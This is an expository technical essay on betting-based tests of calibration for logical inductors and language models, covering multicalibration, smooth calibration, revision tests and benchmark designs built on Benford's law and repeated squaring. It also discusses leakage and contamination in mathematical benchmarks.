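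The trader needs far more claims to detect a smaller error, about 5,550 if 11% of the claims are true instead of 15%. With enough data, the test would reject almost any model, but a tester might not want to reject one for being wrong by one percentage point. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes how to test a range of probabilities by running one betting game for each and reporting the smallest wealth. For example, a tester who allows the true rate to be anywhere from 9.5% to 10.5% makes the trader pay 10.5 cents for a share. Detecting a rate of 15% then takes about 310 claims.

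The trader also has to choose its stakes well. If it acts as though 20% of the claims were true, its growth rate drops to 0.0039 and it needs about 780 claims. If it acts as though 30% were true, it stakes so much that its wealth shrinks in the long run, even though it is right that the claims are underpriced.

A tester who doesn't know the right rate can share the dollar among many traders and watch their total wealth. The total starts at \$1 and never goes below zero, so Ville's inequality applies to it too. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), which tests weather forecasts by betting, uses the same fact about averages. With $K$ traders, each starts with $1/K$ dollars, and the best of them reaches \$20 by itself after about

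$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20+\ln K}{g}$$

claims. For $2^{20}$ traders, about a million, the second term adds about 1,130 claims to the original 245. Each doubling of the trader class costs 57 more claims. For the smaller error of one percentage point, the same million traders would add about 25,700.

The list of traders can be infinite if their shares are unequal, like the weights $2^{-k-b}$ in TradingFirm. A trader with a share $w$ of the dollar needs $\ln(1/w)/g$ claims to make up for starting with less than the full dollar.

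Sharing the dollar also makes answer tables harmless. There are $2^m$ possible tables of answers to $m$ claims, so the trader using each table starts with $2^{-m}$ dollars. If every price is 50 cents and each trader bets all its money on every claim, the trader with the correct table doubles its money $m$ times and ends with \$1, while the others lose everything. The traders' total is still \$1, so the correct table's perfect record is no evidence against the prices.

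Testing a longer program requires more claims, even when the program has found a real pattern. A class of $2^{2{,}000}$ programs would add about 113,000 claims to the test in the example. These counts include only claims on which the trader bets. If the 15% rate holds only for one kind of claim, which makes up a tenth of the benchmark, the benchmark needs 2,450 claims instead of the original 245.

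### What it means for the prices to be right

Ville's inequality assumes that each claim has a probability of being true, but a digit of pi isn't random. If we apply that assumption literally, the only right price for "this digit is a 7" is \$0 or \$1. Suppose the price is always 10 cents. A trader that computes the digits can stake all its money every time, multiplying its wealth by 10 on each true claim and by 1.11 on each false one. Starting with \$1, it reaches \$20 within 29 claims, whatever the digits are. Yet 10 cents may be the best possible price for a reasoner that doesn't have time to compute the digits.

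Arithmetic isn't random, but the tester can supply randomness by drawing claims at random from a large pool. The prices are then right relative to a class of traders if no bet those traders could place makes a profit on average over the pool. For example, in every group of claims the traders can recognise, 10% of those priced at 10 cents should be true. Ville's inequality holds for these traders because the draw is random, but the conclusion applies only to the pool.

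The argument also works without assuming that the answers are random. Each of the $2^m$ possible lists of answers gets a weight, which is the product of $p_i$ for every true claim and $1-p_i$ for every false one. The lists on which a given trader reaches \$20 have a total weight of at most 1/20. This follows from counting, like the earlier fact that few files can shrink by 20 bits. If a trader chosen before the answers were known reaches \$20, the actual answers belong to a set of small total weight that the tester picked out in advance.

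On this second reading, the prices are right if no trader in the class gets rich. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, restates a classical version for infinite sequences of bits, in which a sequence is *computably random* if no computable trader with limited credit can make unlimited gains by betting on it at fair odds. The binary digits of pi are not computably random, because a program can compute them, but traders with too little time to compute them may all fail to make unlimited gains.

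Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, developed a finite definition of this kind for predictions such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. They give an example in which half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and half are certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. Predicting one half for every case is then the best computationally feasible description. They do not assume that the outcomes are random, so the definition also fits mathematical claims.

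Let $x$ be a claim drawn from some distribution, $f(x)$ its price and $y$ its truth value. Let $\tilde y$ be an invented truth value, which is 1 with probability $f(x)$. A distinguisher $A$ is a program that looks at a claim with an answer attached and outputs 0 or 1. The prices are *outcome indistinguishable* up to an error $\varepsilon$ if, for every distinguisher in the class,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

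A distinguisher is a trader in disguise. Let $t(x)=A(x,1)-A(x,0)$, which is 1, 0 or −1. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, $A(x,y)=A(x,0)+y\,t(x)$, and the same holds for $\tilde y$. The quantity between the bars is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[t(x)\,(y-f(x))\big],$$

which is the average profit per claim of a trader that buys $t(x)$ shares. If the class also contains the opposite of each trader, the definition says exactly that none of them earns more than $\varepsilon$ per claim on average.

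### How much the traders may see

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access to the predictor. At the first, the distinguisher sees only claims and their answers. At the second, it also sees the probability the predictor assigns to each of those claims. At the third, it can ask for the probability of any other claim, and at the fourth, it can read the predictor's code.

At the second level, the requirement is essentially *multicalibration*, or calibration within every group on a list. For example, if the list includes claims about digits and claims about graphs, about 30% of the claims priced at 30 cents in each group should be true. Dwork and colleagues prove that outcome indistinguishability for a class of distinguishers follows from multicalibration for a closely related list of groups, and vice versa. Calibration over all claims together is a much weaker requirement. If 10% of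 the claims in a benchmark are true, a model that assigns 10% to every claim meets it.

How large a predictor must be to pass depends on the traders, not on how complicated the truth is. For distinguishers of size $s$ (the number of elementary operations in a circuit), some predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ passes at the second level. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) gives a similar bound. For yes-or-no outcomes, it groups the cases into about $1/\varepsilon$ pieces, and within each piece no distinguisher up to the chosen size can do much better than the piece's average.

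The third level is much more demanding. If a distinguisher of size $s$ may query up to $q$ other prices, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct has size $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. They prove, under a plausible assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, that no construction can entirely avoid this kind of growth. Traders in logical induction are closest to the third level because they may base their orders on the price of any sentence, as is a tester who asks a language model about related claims before betting. A model can therefore pass a test on a fixed list of claims and prices and still lose to traders of the same size that can query it for other prices.

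Researchers have recently worked out how much data it takes to learn a multicalibrated predictor. They measure the error in a group $S$ by

$$\sum_v\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1[x\in S]\;\mathbf 1[f(x)=v]\;(y-v)\big]\Big|,$$

where the sum runs over the prices $v$ that the predictor uses and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This equals the best average profit of a trader that bets at most one share per claim, only in this group, and chooses separately at each price whether to buy or sell.

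*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, up to logarithmic factors, getting this error below $\varepsilon$ in every group takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For calibration over all claims together, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ are enough. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 corresponds to 8,000 examples in the first case and 400 in the second. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, as the number of traders does in the betting test.

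With a fixed list of groups, the exponent returns to 2, because the learner can record the average in every overlap between groups. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to predictors that report several quantities in linked levels. The exponent rises to 4 for two levels and 5 for three. All these results are about learning new prices from examples, whereas the betting calculation checks prices that a model has already given.

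### Traders who see only the price

A trader that knows nothing about a claim except its price can still profit if the model is miscalibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, study such traders under another name. Their *smooth calibration error* is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that change by no more than their input does. We can read $\eta(f(x))$ as the number of shares to buy at the price $f(x)$. The error is then the best average profit per claim for a trader that buys or sells at most one share and changes its order only gradually as the price changes. The traders in logical induction are continuous in the prices too.

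The definition has an exact link to accuracy. The *post-processing gap* $\mathrm{pGap}(f)$ is the largest reduction in the average squared error that anyone could achieve by replacing each price $v$ with $v+\eta(v)$, where $\eta$ again changes no faster than its input and the new price stays between 0 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that for every predictor and every distribution of claims,

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\;\le\;\mathrm{pGap}(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f).$$

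For the right-hand inequality, we expand the squared error after a correction $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f-\eta(f))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)\,\eta(f)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(f)^2\big].$$

The last term isn't negative and the middle expectation is at most $\mathrm{smCE}(f)$, so no correction reduces the error by more than $2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$. For the left-hand inequality, if a trader $\eta$ makes an average profit of $\beta$, we can move each price by $\beta\,\eta(f)$. The middle term then reduces the error by $2\beta^2$, and the last term adds back at most $\beta^2$. If a new price falls outside $[0,1]$, moving it to the nearer endpoint can only reduce the error further. The error therefore drops by at least $\beta^2$.

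If all claims cost 10 cents and 15% are true, a trader who buys one share of each earns an average of 5 cents per share. Changing the forecast from 10% to 15% reduces the average squared error by 0.0025, which is the square of 0.05.

At the other end of the range, suppose half the claims cost 49 cents and are all true, and the other half cost 51 cents and are all false. A trader with no smoothness condition would buy at 49 and sell at 51, earning 51 cents per claim. A smooth trader can change its order by only 0.02 shares between these two prices, so it earns about half a cent. The best smooth correction sets all prices to 50 cents, which reduces the squared error by 0.0101, almost twice the smooth trader's profit of 0.0051. By the standard of smooth calibration, this model is nearly calibrated, since moving each price by one cent would make it perfectly calibrated. A tester who wants to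 measure how well the prices separate true claims from false ones needs a larger class of traders.

One reason to accept this blind spot is that no deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration with sharp price bands if the outcomes may depend on its forecasts. The earlier sentence $\chi$, which is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, makes every price wrong. Svozil cites V'yugin's stronger result that a randomised sequence of outcomes makes any given computable forecaster fail calibration with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed that a deterministic forecaster can achieve calibration if the bands have smooth edges.

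The link to squared error also suggests why trained systems may be well calibrated. If a simple correction to a network's final output could noticeably reduce its error, further training would probably find it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this heuristic explanation and also give a version of the theorem for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) uses a related idea to prove that calibration error is small when training penalizes large weights. For a language model, the argument applies to next-token probabilities on text like its training data, but not to a percentage the model writes when asked about a conjecture.

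### Betting on revisions

Under the condition of no expected net update, today's price should equal the expected later price. A trader can test this by buying a claim today and selling it after the model has reasoned for longer, without ever learning whether the claim is true.

The wealth formula still works with the later price in place of $\theta_i$, since the method covers any quantity between 0 and 1. Suppose a price of 30 cents always moves to either 20 or 40 cents, and rises 65% of the time, when a fair price would rise half the time. A trader that buys three shares per dollar of wealth multiplies its wealth by 1.3 or 0.7 at each revision, and its log wealth grows by about 0.046 on average. It reaches \$20 after about 66 revisions, possibly before any of the claims has resolved.

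Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader of this kind to prove that each price in a logical inductor converges. The trader buys below one level and sells above a higher one, so it would profit repeatedly if the price kept crossing both. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) shows that a series of forecasts for one event is calibrated as a whole exactly when its revisions meet a certain condition, so a tester can check calibration from the revisions alone.

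He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' revisions are predictable. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, opinions posted on the forum r/ChangeMyView and decisions to accept conference papers. A separate model read the reasoning and assigned a belief between 0 and 1 to each stage. The researchers then fitted the line

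$$b_{\text{later}}-b_{\text{earlier}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{earlier}}+\text{error}$$

and took the slope $\beta_1$ as the score. It should be 0 if the current belief doesn't predict the revision. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and prompt. The three exceptions all involved conference papers and a prompt with instructions to stick to the model's first view. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At 0.037, beliefs of 80% and 20% move about 2 percentage points further apart with each step. Telling the models to think critically only lowered the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

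Setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores on forecasting questions, but He and colleagues did not establish this link for paper decisions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may be different in current systems.

The slope also misses some predictable changes in belief. If a model raises every belief by 5 points at each step, the slope is exactly 0 because $\beta_0$ accounts for the whole drift, yet a trader could earn 5 cents on every share. The slope can also be wrong because a judge model estimates the beliefs from the text. If the reasoning only becomes more one-sided in tone, the judge may record a rising belief even though the model being tested would have given the same number if asked.

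Random errors in the readings have the opposite effect. If the judge overrates a belief at one stage, the next reading will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the reading errors one of 5, this alone produces a slope of about −0.06. As long as the errors at different stages are independent, they can therefore hide entrenchment but can't create it.

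*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for such noise when it tests whether agents update their beliefs predictably during a search. It relates each revision to the part of the current belief that the previous belief predicts, because the error in the previous reading shouldn't affect the next revision. The study also compares how far beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. If revisions are unpredictable, the squared changes in a price must on average add up to the fall in $p(1-p)$. For a digit claim priced at 10 cents, which ends at 0 or a dollar, the average squared change and the fall are both 0.09. If a price goes from 50 cents to 70, back to 50 and up to 70 again, its squared changes add up to 0.12, but $p(1-p)$ falls by only 0.04. If a model's prices do this regularly, a trader can buy at 50 and sell at 70.

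Other studies test whether models update as people do. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a model's change in confidence after a news item with the change in human forecasts. A model could match people closely and still revise its forecasts predictably, if people do too.

### Fixing the class and adding a trader

Someone can build a system that withstands any fixed list of continuous traders by combining them into one trader, as TradingFirm does, and using MarketMaker to find prices at which the combined trader earns almost nothing. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) compares the calibration results for logical inductors with *defensive forecasting*, which likewise chooses forecasts so that continuous betting strategies can't build up unlimited capital. The method works whatever the answers turn out to be, so a system can pass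 a test against these traders without knowing any mathematics beyond what the traders can use.

Even if each trader fails against some system, there may be no system that withstands every trader. Svozil proves that this is the case in ordinary price speculation. For every trading program that always returns an exact order, there is a sequence of prices on which it never gains, but for every program that generates constantly changing prices, there is a trader that profits at every step. If the bets are on decidable mathematical claims, this second trader can compute the answers. It profits on every claim that the system hasn't priced at exactly $0 or $1, although it may need far more time than the system had.

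A logical inductor withstands all polynomial-time traders, and therefore any smaller class of them, but traders that need more than polynomial time may still exploit it. Extra information can help a trader as much as extra time. Dwork and colleagues point out that if the cases are described in more detail, a predictor that passed before will probably fail against distinguishers that can use the new details.

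Adding one more trader to a list of 500 increases the number of claims needed in the earlier example by less than one, provided that the trader joins before the answers arrive. If the tester designs the trader after seeing the answers, its winnings on those claims prove nothing, for the same reason that an answer table's don't, and it has to start again on new claims. The tester can hold back a cent of the original dollar for traders designed later. A trader that starts with that cent has to multiply it by 2,000 to reach \$20, which takes about 620 new claims if it finds a group priced at 10 cents of which 15% are true.

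## Benchmarks of mathematical claims

A tester who keeps adding traders needs a steady supply of new claims, and a short program can generate as many mathematical claims as the tester wants. Two guarantees for logical inductors suggest which claims to generate. If the answers have no usable pattern, the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies implies that prices settle at the fraction of claims that are true. If every claim in a family is a theorem, provability induction implies that prices approach a dollar, even when the proofs come much later.

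### The Benford test

Under Benford's law, the frequency of a first digit $d$ in a list of numbers is $\log_{10}(1+1/d)$, which is about 30.1% for a 1 and 4.6% for a 9. Many lists of numbers follow this law, and the powers of 3 provably do. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) used the law to test programs that must assign probabilities to sentences within a time limit, a year before the theory of logical induction appeared.

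The test uses claims of the form "the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a 1", where $n$ is the number of arrows. With one arrow the number is $3^3=27$, and with two it is $3^{27}=7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$. With three arrows it is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s, and people will probably never learn its first digit. All these numbers are powers of 3, so it is reasonable to guess that they also follow Benford's law, though nobody has proved it. A program passes the test if its probability for the $n$th claim tends to $\log_{10}2\approx 0.30103$ as $n$ grows.

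As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program can pass by printing 0.30103 every time. Their general version therefore requires the right frequency for every *irreducible pattern*. This is an infinite set of decidable sentences that a program can recognise quickly and whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. To make that exact, let a program $W$ of $k$ bits quickly select some of the sentences, and let $r$ be the share of provable ones among the first $m$ it selects. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ if some constant $c$ satisfies

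$$|r-p|<\frac{c\,k\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}$$

for every $W$ and every $m\ge 3$ for which $W$ selects at least $m$ sentences. Real coin tosses satisfy this condition with probability 1. Longer programs get more leeway because there are more of them, and some will pick out a lucky run by chance.

No finite list of answers can violate the condition, because $c$ can be any size. Even with $c=1$, the leeway for a 100-bit program stays above 5 percentage points until the program has selected about 11 million sentences.

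Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that passes the general test. In effect, it searches for the right group of sentences to compare a new one with. For each candidate probability $P$ and each short program $Y$ that accepts the new sentence, it looks for a short program $X$ such that the fraction of true sentences among the settled ones that both $X$ and $Y$ accept is close to $P$. The algorithm returns the $P$ that does best against its least favourable $Y$. It isn't practical, because it has to try every program up to a certain length.

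The original test is also a poor benchmark for a language model. Only the first two claims have easily available answers, and both are false, since 27 begins with a 2 and 7,625,597,484,987 with a 7. A model trained on text about Benford's law can output 30.1% without having learned anything from the sequence.

### A finite version

A better benchmark would use claims that the tester can settle cheaply but the system can't. Repeated squaring provides them. Start with 2, square it, keep the remainder on division by a large number $N$, and repeat this $t$ times to get

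$$r=2^{2^t}\bmod N.$$

Nobody knows a much faster way to find $r$ without the prime factors of $N$, even with many processors. If $N$ has 600 digits and $t$ is ten billion, the squarings take an ordinary processor several hours. But a tester who made $N$ by multiplying two secret primes $P$ and $Q$ can replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder when divided by $(P-1)(Q-1)$ and get the same $r$ in a fraction of a second.

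Each claim in a family states the same property of $r$ for a different $N$. For example, "the first digit of $r^{1000}$ is a 1" should be true about 30.1% of the time by Benford's law, and "$r$ is divisible by 3 or ends in a 7" about 40% of the time. As with the digits of pi, it is only a conjecture that the answers have no pattern a quick program could use.

The benchmark could have ten such families with different frequencies and 2,000 claims in each. The system prices a claim, without enough time to do the squarings, and then sees the answer before it prices the next one. Let $p_i$ be its price for claim $i$ in a family with frequency $q$. The system passes on that family if

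$$|p_i-q|\le 0.03\quad\text{for at least 950 of the claims } i=1001,\ldots,2000.$$

The tolerance of 3 cents and the fixed range of claims stand in for the limit in the theorem. The test also permits a few exceptions, so one garbled answer doesn't make the whole family fail.

A system that always assigns 30.1% fails a test with ten frequencies, but a few lines of code that average the earlier answers in each family would usually pass. After 1,000 answers, the standard error of that average is about 1.5 points. The tester can therefore add to each family 200 claims whose $t$ is small enough that the system has time for the squarings. On these claims in the 30.1% family, a system that keeps assigning 30.1% gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while one that does the calculation gets close to 0.

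Calibration alone would not show this difference, because the system that ignores the calculation is perfectly calibrated. Paleka et al. give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten, but has a better Brier score when summed over all the cardinals (0.85 rather than 0.99).

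The tester should also check the claims for patterns. Suppose they fix 50 selection rules in advance, such as "claims where $N$ ends in a 3", and each rule selects 1,000 claims from each of the 10 families. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the frequency in any of these 500 selections differs from the expected frequency by more than 7 points is at most about 5%. If a selection is off by 15 points, the family probably has a pattern, and a system may be right to move away from $q$ on those claims.

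### A score for learning ahead of proof

Garrabrant and colleagues explain provability induction with a story in which Srinivasa Ramanujan keeps producing formulas without proofs and G. H. Hardy slowly verifies them. After enough of the formulas turn out to be right, Hardy starts to trust new ones long before he can prove them.

A score for this ability can compare the computing a system needs to become confident with the computing a prover needs to find a proof. Let $b(\phi)$ be the smallest allowance at which the system prices the theorem $\phi$ at 95 cents or more and keeps it there at every larger allowance tested. Let $B(\phi)$ be the computing that a fixed reference prover uses to prove $\phi$. The system's *lead* is

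$$L(\phi)=\log_2\frac{B(\phi)}{b(\phi)}.$$

If the prover takes an hour and the system takes 3.5 seconds on the same hardware, the lead is about 10. Halving the system's time would raise it to about 11.

The theory supports requiring the price to stay high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to keep the price of the $n$th theorem in such a family close to a dollar from day $n$ onwards. If the proof arrives on day $f(n)$, the lead measured in days is therefore at least $\log_2(f(n)/n)$ for all large enough $n$. For $f(n)=2^n$ this is $n-\log_2 n$, which grows without limit.

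The lead in computing time may be much smaller, or even negative, because a logical inductor can take longer to calculate one day's prices than a prover would take to find the proof. The inductor still gets ahead eventually if the proofs take long enough to find, since the theorem holds however fast $f$ grows.

One example is a family of programs that each run for hours and then print the remainder when a square number is divided by 7. The claim about each program is that it prints 0, 1, 2 or 4, which is always true because a square can't leave any other remainder. A system could become confident in these claims by recalling this fact, or by generalizing from the programs run so far, none of which has printed 3, 5 or 6.

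A good prover can also use this fact. It can prove the fact by checking only seven cases, so it could settle every claim in seconds and leave the system with little or no lead over the prover. This problem is general, because a tester who knows beforehand that a whole family of claims is true usually has a proof of it. If a pattern has no known proof, the tester has to run every program. Running 1,000 programs for an hour each takes about six weeks on one processor, or an hour on 1,000 processors.

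The benchmark also needs false claims, because otherwise a system that assigns probability 1 to every claim immediately gets the largest possible lead. Half of the programs could instead print the remainder when a sum of two squares is divided by 7, which is 0, 1, 2 or 4 only about 51% of the time. The tester can then report the lead together with the share of false claims that the system assigned a probability of 0.95 or more.

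The reference prover has to stay the same, because a faster one would reduce the lead of a system that hadn't changed. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) provides one candidate, a prover released with its weights, training data and training code, so other researchers can rerun or rebuild it. It's far from the strongest prover, and it will fail on some theorems. If it stops at a fixed limit without a proof, the tester knows only a lower bound on the lead. The tester can still calculate the exact median lead if all the failures are in the upper half, but an average would need a value for each failure.

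Computation can be measured in dollars instead of time. *OEIS Open*, a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences, records how much each run had spent when it resolved a conjecture. The average cost per resolved conjecture ranged from \$6 to \$10 across models, and the most expensive cost \$47. A tester could ask another system to assign probabilities to the same conjectures with budgets of 1 cent, 10 cents and \$1, then calculate its lead over the resolving run in dollars.

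### Claims that never get an answer

Conjectures from the literature may not get an answer, unlike the claims in these generated families. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly sampled recent mathematics papers. They asked OpenAI's models to prove or refute each conjecture in up to three passes, with a stronger model trying whatever the previous one left unresolved. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and left 75 conjectures unresolved.

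If all these answers were correct, 44% of the settled conjectures would be true. For the whole sample, the figure could be from 27.5% (if all the unresolved conjectures are false) to 65% (if all of them are true). A model with an average price of 60 cents would look overconfident on the settled conjectures, even though 60% of the full sample might be true.

The result also depends on how long the tester keeps trying. The first pass produced 33 proofs and 49 counterexamples, so about 40% of the conjectures it settled were true. The third pass produced 11 proofs and 6 counterexamples, or about 65% true. This may be because models often find easy counterexamples quickly, while true conjectures need more work. A tester who stops after one pass would therefore get a different calibration curve than one who continues, even with the same prices.

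In an extreme form of this problem, a question's inclusion in the benchmark reveals its answer. Paleka et al. describe a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. A mathematical example is the claim "this program eventually stops", which running the program can confirm but can't refute. If a tester keeps only the claims settled by running the programs, all of them are true, and a model that infers this can price each at a dollar.

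Paleka et al. recommend using only questions for which the tester could verify every possible answer by the time of the test. "This program stops within a billion steps" meets that condition, but an open conjecture generally doesn't, however large the budget. The best model on the full *OEIS Open* set resolved 30% at \$50 per conjecture, and the best on a random subset of 100 resolved 44% at \$200 per conjecture. The rate rises by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, so resolving nearly every conjecture would soon become too expensive.

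The recorded answers to settled conjectures can be wrong too. Jenne and colleagues had a language model review the proposed solutions, and it judged 84% of them correct, but no experts checked them. Some of the counterexamples were trivial cases that the conjecture's author probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point. A model that priced the intended conjecture at 90 cents would lose money on such a refutation, even though it may have judged the mathematics well.

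Formal proofs reduce the risk of a wrong proof, but not the risk that the formal statement misrepresents the original problem. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* used software to translate mathematical problems into Lean, then checked a sample of the statements that a prover had proved. Only about 43% of the sampled statements were faithful to the original problem. Many of the others were true but concerned a side fact.

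### Answers the model may have seen

A model may also know an answer from its training data. Stated training cutoffs don't reliably prevent this, because companies publish them to tell users when a model's knowledge may be out of date, not to separate test data from training data. Paleka et al. tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15 of that year. They couldn't rule out that the model had guessed well, because by October the press was already discussing a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit if its weights don't change afterwards.

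Searching the web causes similar problems. Search engines often get the date of a page wrong, and they rank old pages using newer knowledge. In mathematics, such a ranking might push an obscure old lemma to the top of the results because somebody later used it to prove the conjecture. One set-up in *OEIS Open* avoids live search by giving the models a copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, in a container without internet access. The copy didn't improve their results.

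The wording of a claim can leak information about whether it is true, even if the claim is new. Paleka et al. found that weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions that a model had generated from news articles for one benchmark. A mathematical benchmark would have the same fault if its true claims came from published theorems and its false ones from careless edits to them. Testers can check for this by training a simple classifier on surface features such as length and choice of symbols. If the classifier beats the base rate on new claims, a language model could also beat it without doing any mathematics.

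Related claims can make an overconfident model look skilful. Suppose 500 claims are all true if a certain unproved lemma holds and all false otherwise. A model that assigns the lemma a probability of 50% should assign the same probability to every claim. A model that instead bets on the lemma being true has an even chance of a perfect score. If a tester compares many models, the winner will probably be one that made this bet and got lucky. Taking one claim from each source, as Jenne and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since different papers may depend on the same lemma.

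If a tester picks a new $N$ for every repeated-squaring claim after the model's release, the training data can't have contained the answers. The model may still have learned the general pattern, such as Benford's law. This doesn't matter if the test only measures how good the system's probabilities are, but it counts as leakage if the test is meant to show the system learning from the deductive process. That test needs a pattern that isn't in any textbook.

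### Calibration on open conjectures

No published study seems to test either guarantee directly on a trained system. The closest evidence on open mathematics comes from Khaitan and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to predict whether it would resolve each of 87 conjectures. The model's forecasts of its own success compare with the results as follows.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share resolved |
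|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The forecasts implied about 54 successes, but the model had 9. A trader who sold one share of each claim at the model's price would have earned about 51 cents per claim. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate of 10.3% and always forecast it would have scored 0.093.

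The researchers told the model to list conjectures it could probably resolve in one or two focused sessions, then let several copies of it work on the whole list in parallel for about three weeks. The extra time should have made its forecasts too low, if anything.

The model also chose the conjectures itself and kept only those to which it gave at least 50%, but this doesn't explain the overconfidence. If 70% of the claims to which a model gives 70% come true, discarding every claim below 50% doesn't change that. Unlike selecting claims by whether they get an answer, selecting them by their forecast probability doesn't disturb calibration. However, the study can't show how well calibrated the model's forecasts below 50% are.

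The forecasts did contain some information. In a randomly chosen pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the resolved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only 9 successes, the 71% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points by a common approximation. The successes also weren't independent, because one argument resolved two linked conjectures and another resolved three.

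Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. For example, it gave a 90% chance of solving a problem about minimal surfaces, then reduced the problem to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove. A trader who sees only the price can correct much of this overconfidence by selling everything. The study doesn't test whether a model is equally overconfident about the truth of conjectures.

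### Do critics predict success?

Researchers usually judge a prover's critic by how many theorems the prover solves, which is a poor measure of the critic's calibration. Calibration can be checked more directly in *VERITAS*, where the critic assigns each theorem that simple sampling failed to prove a probability that search will succeed. Among theorems the critic rated below 10%, search proved 2 of 23 when Claude Haiku 5.5 served as both prover and critic, and 1 of 29 when GPT-6 Luna did. Across all theorems that reached the search, the success rates were 54% and 56%, respectively.

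So the theorems with low ratings did turn out to be hard, and the success rates of 9% and 3% are consistent with the ratings. But the numbers are small, and for 2 successes in 23 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. The ratings may also have caused some of the failures, because *VERITAS* normally gives theorems with low ratings a smaller search budget.

Cutting the budget for unpromising theorems reduced the computation used in the search by 21% to 29%. This saving measures a different aspect of the critic's quality than calibration does, because a critic with badly calibrated probabilities can achieve it if it assigns lower probabilities to hard theorems than to easy ones.

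The critic in *NanoProof*, like *LeanProgress*, estimates how much of a proof remains, so a tester would first have to turn its estimates into probabilities of success within a budget. Sonoda and colleagues use idealised training labels that record whether the prover reaches a verified proof within its remaining budget. With a few thousand such labels from theorems outside the training data, a tester could run the betting test on a critic just as on a language model.

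### Why fixed sets wear out

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected Tier 4 and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Scores have also come close to 100% on miniF2F, the set of competition problems used to test *VERITAS*. Kripner and Straka cite a score of 99.6% by another prover, Seed-Prover.

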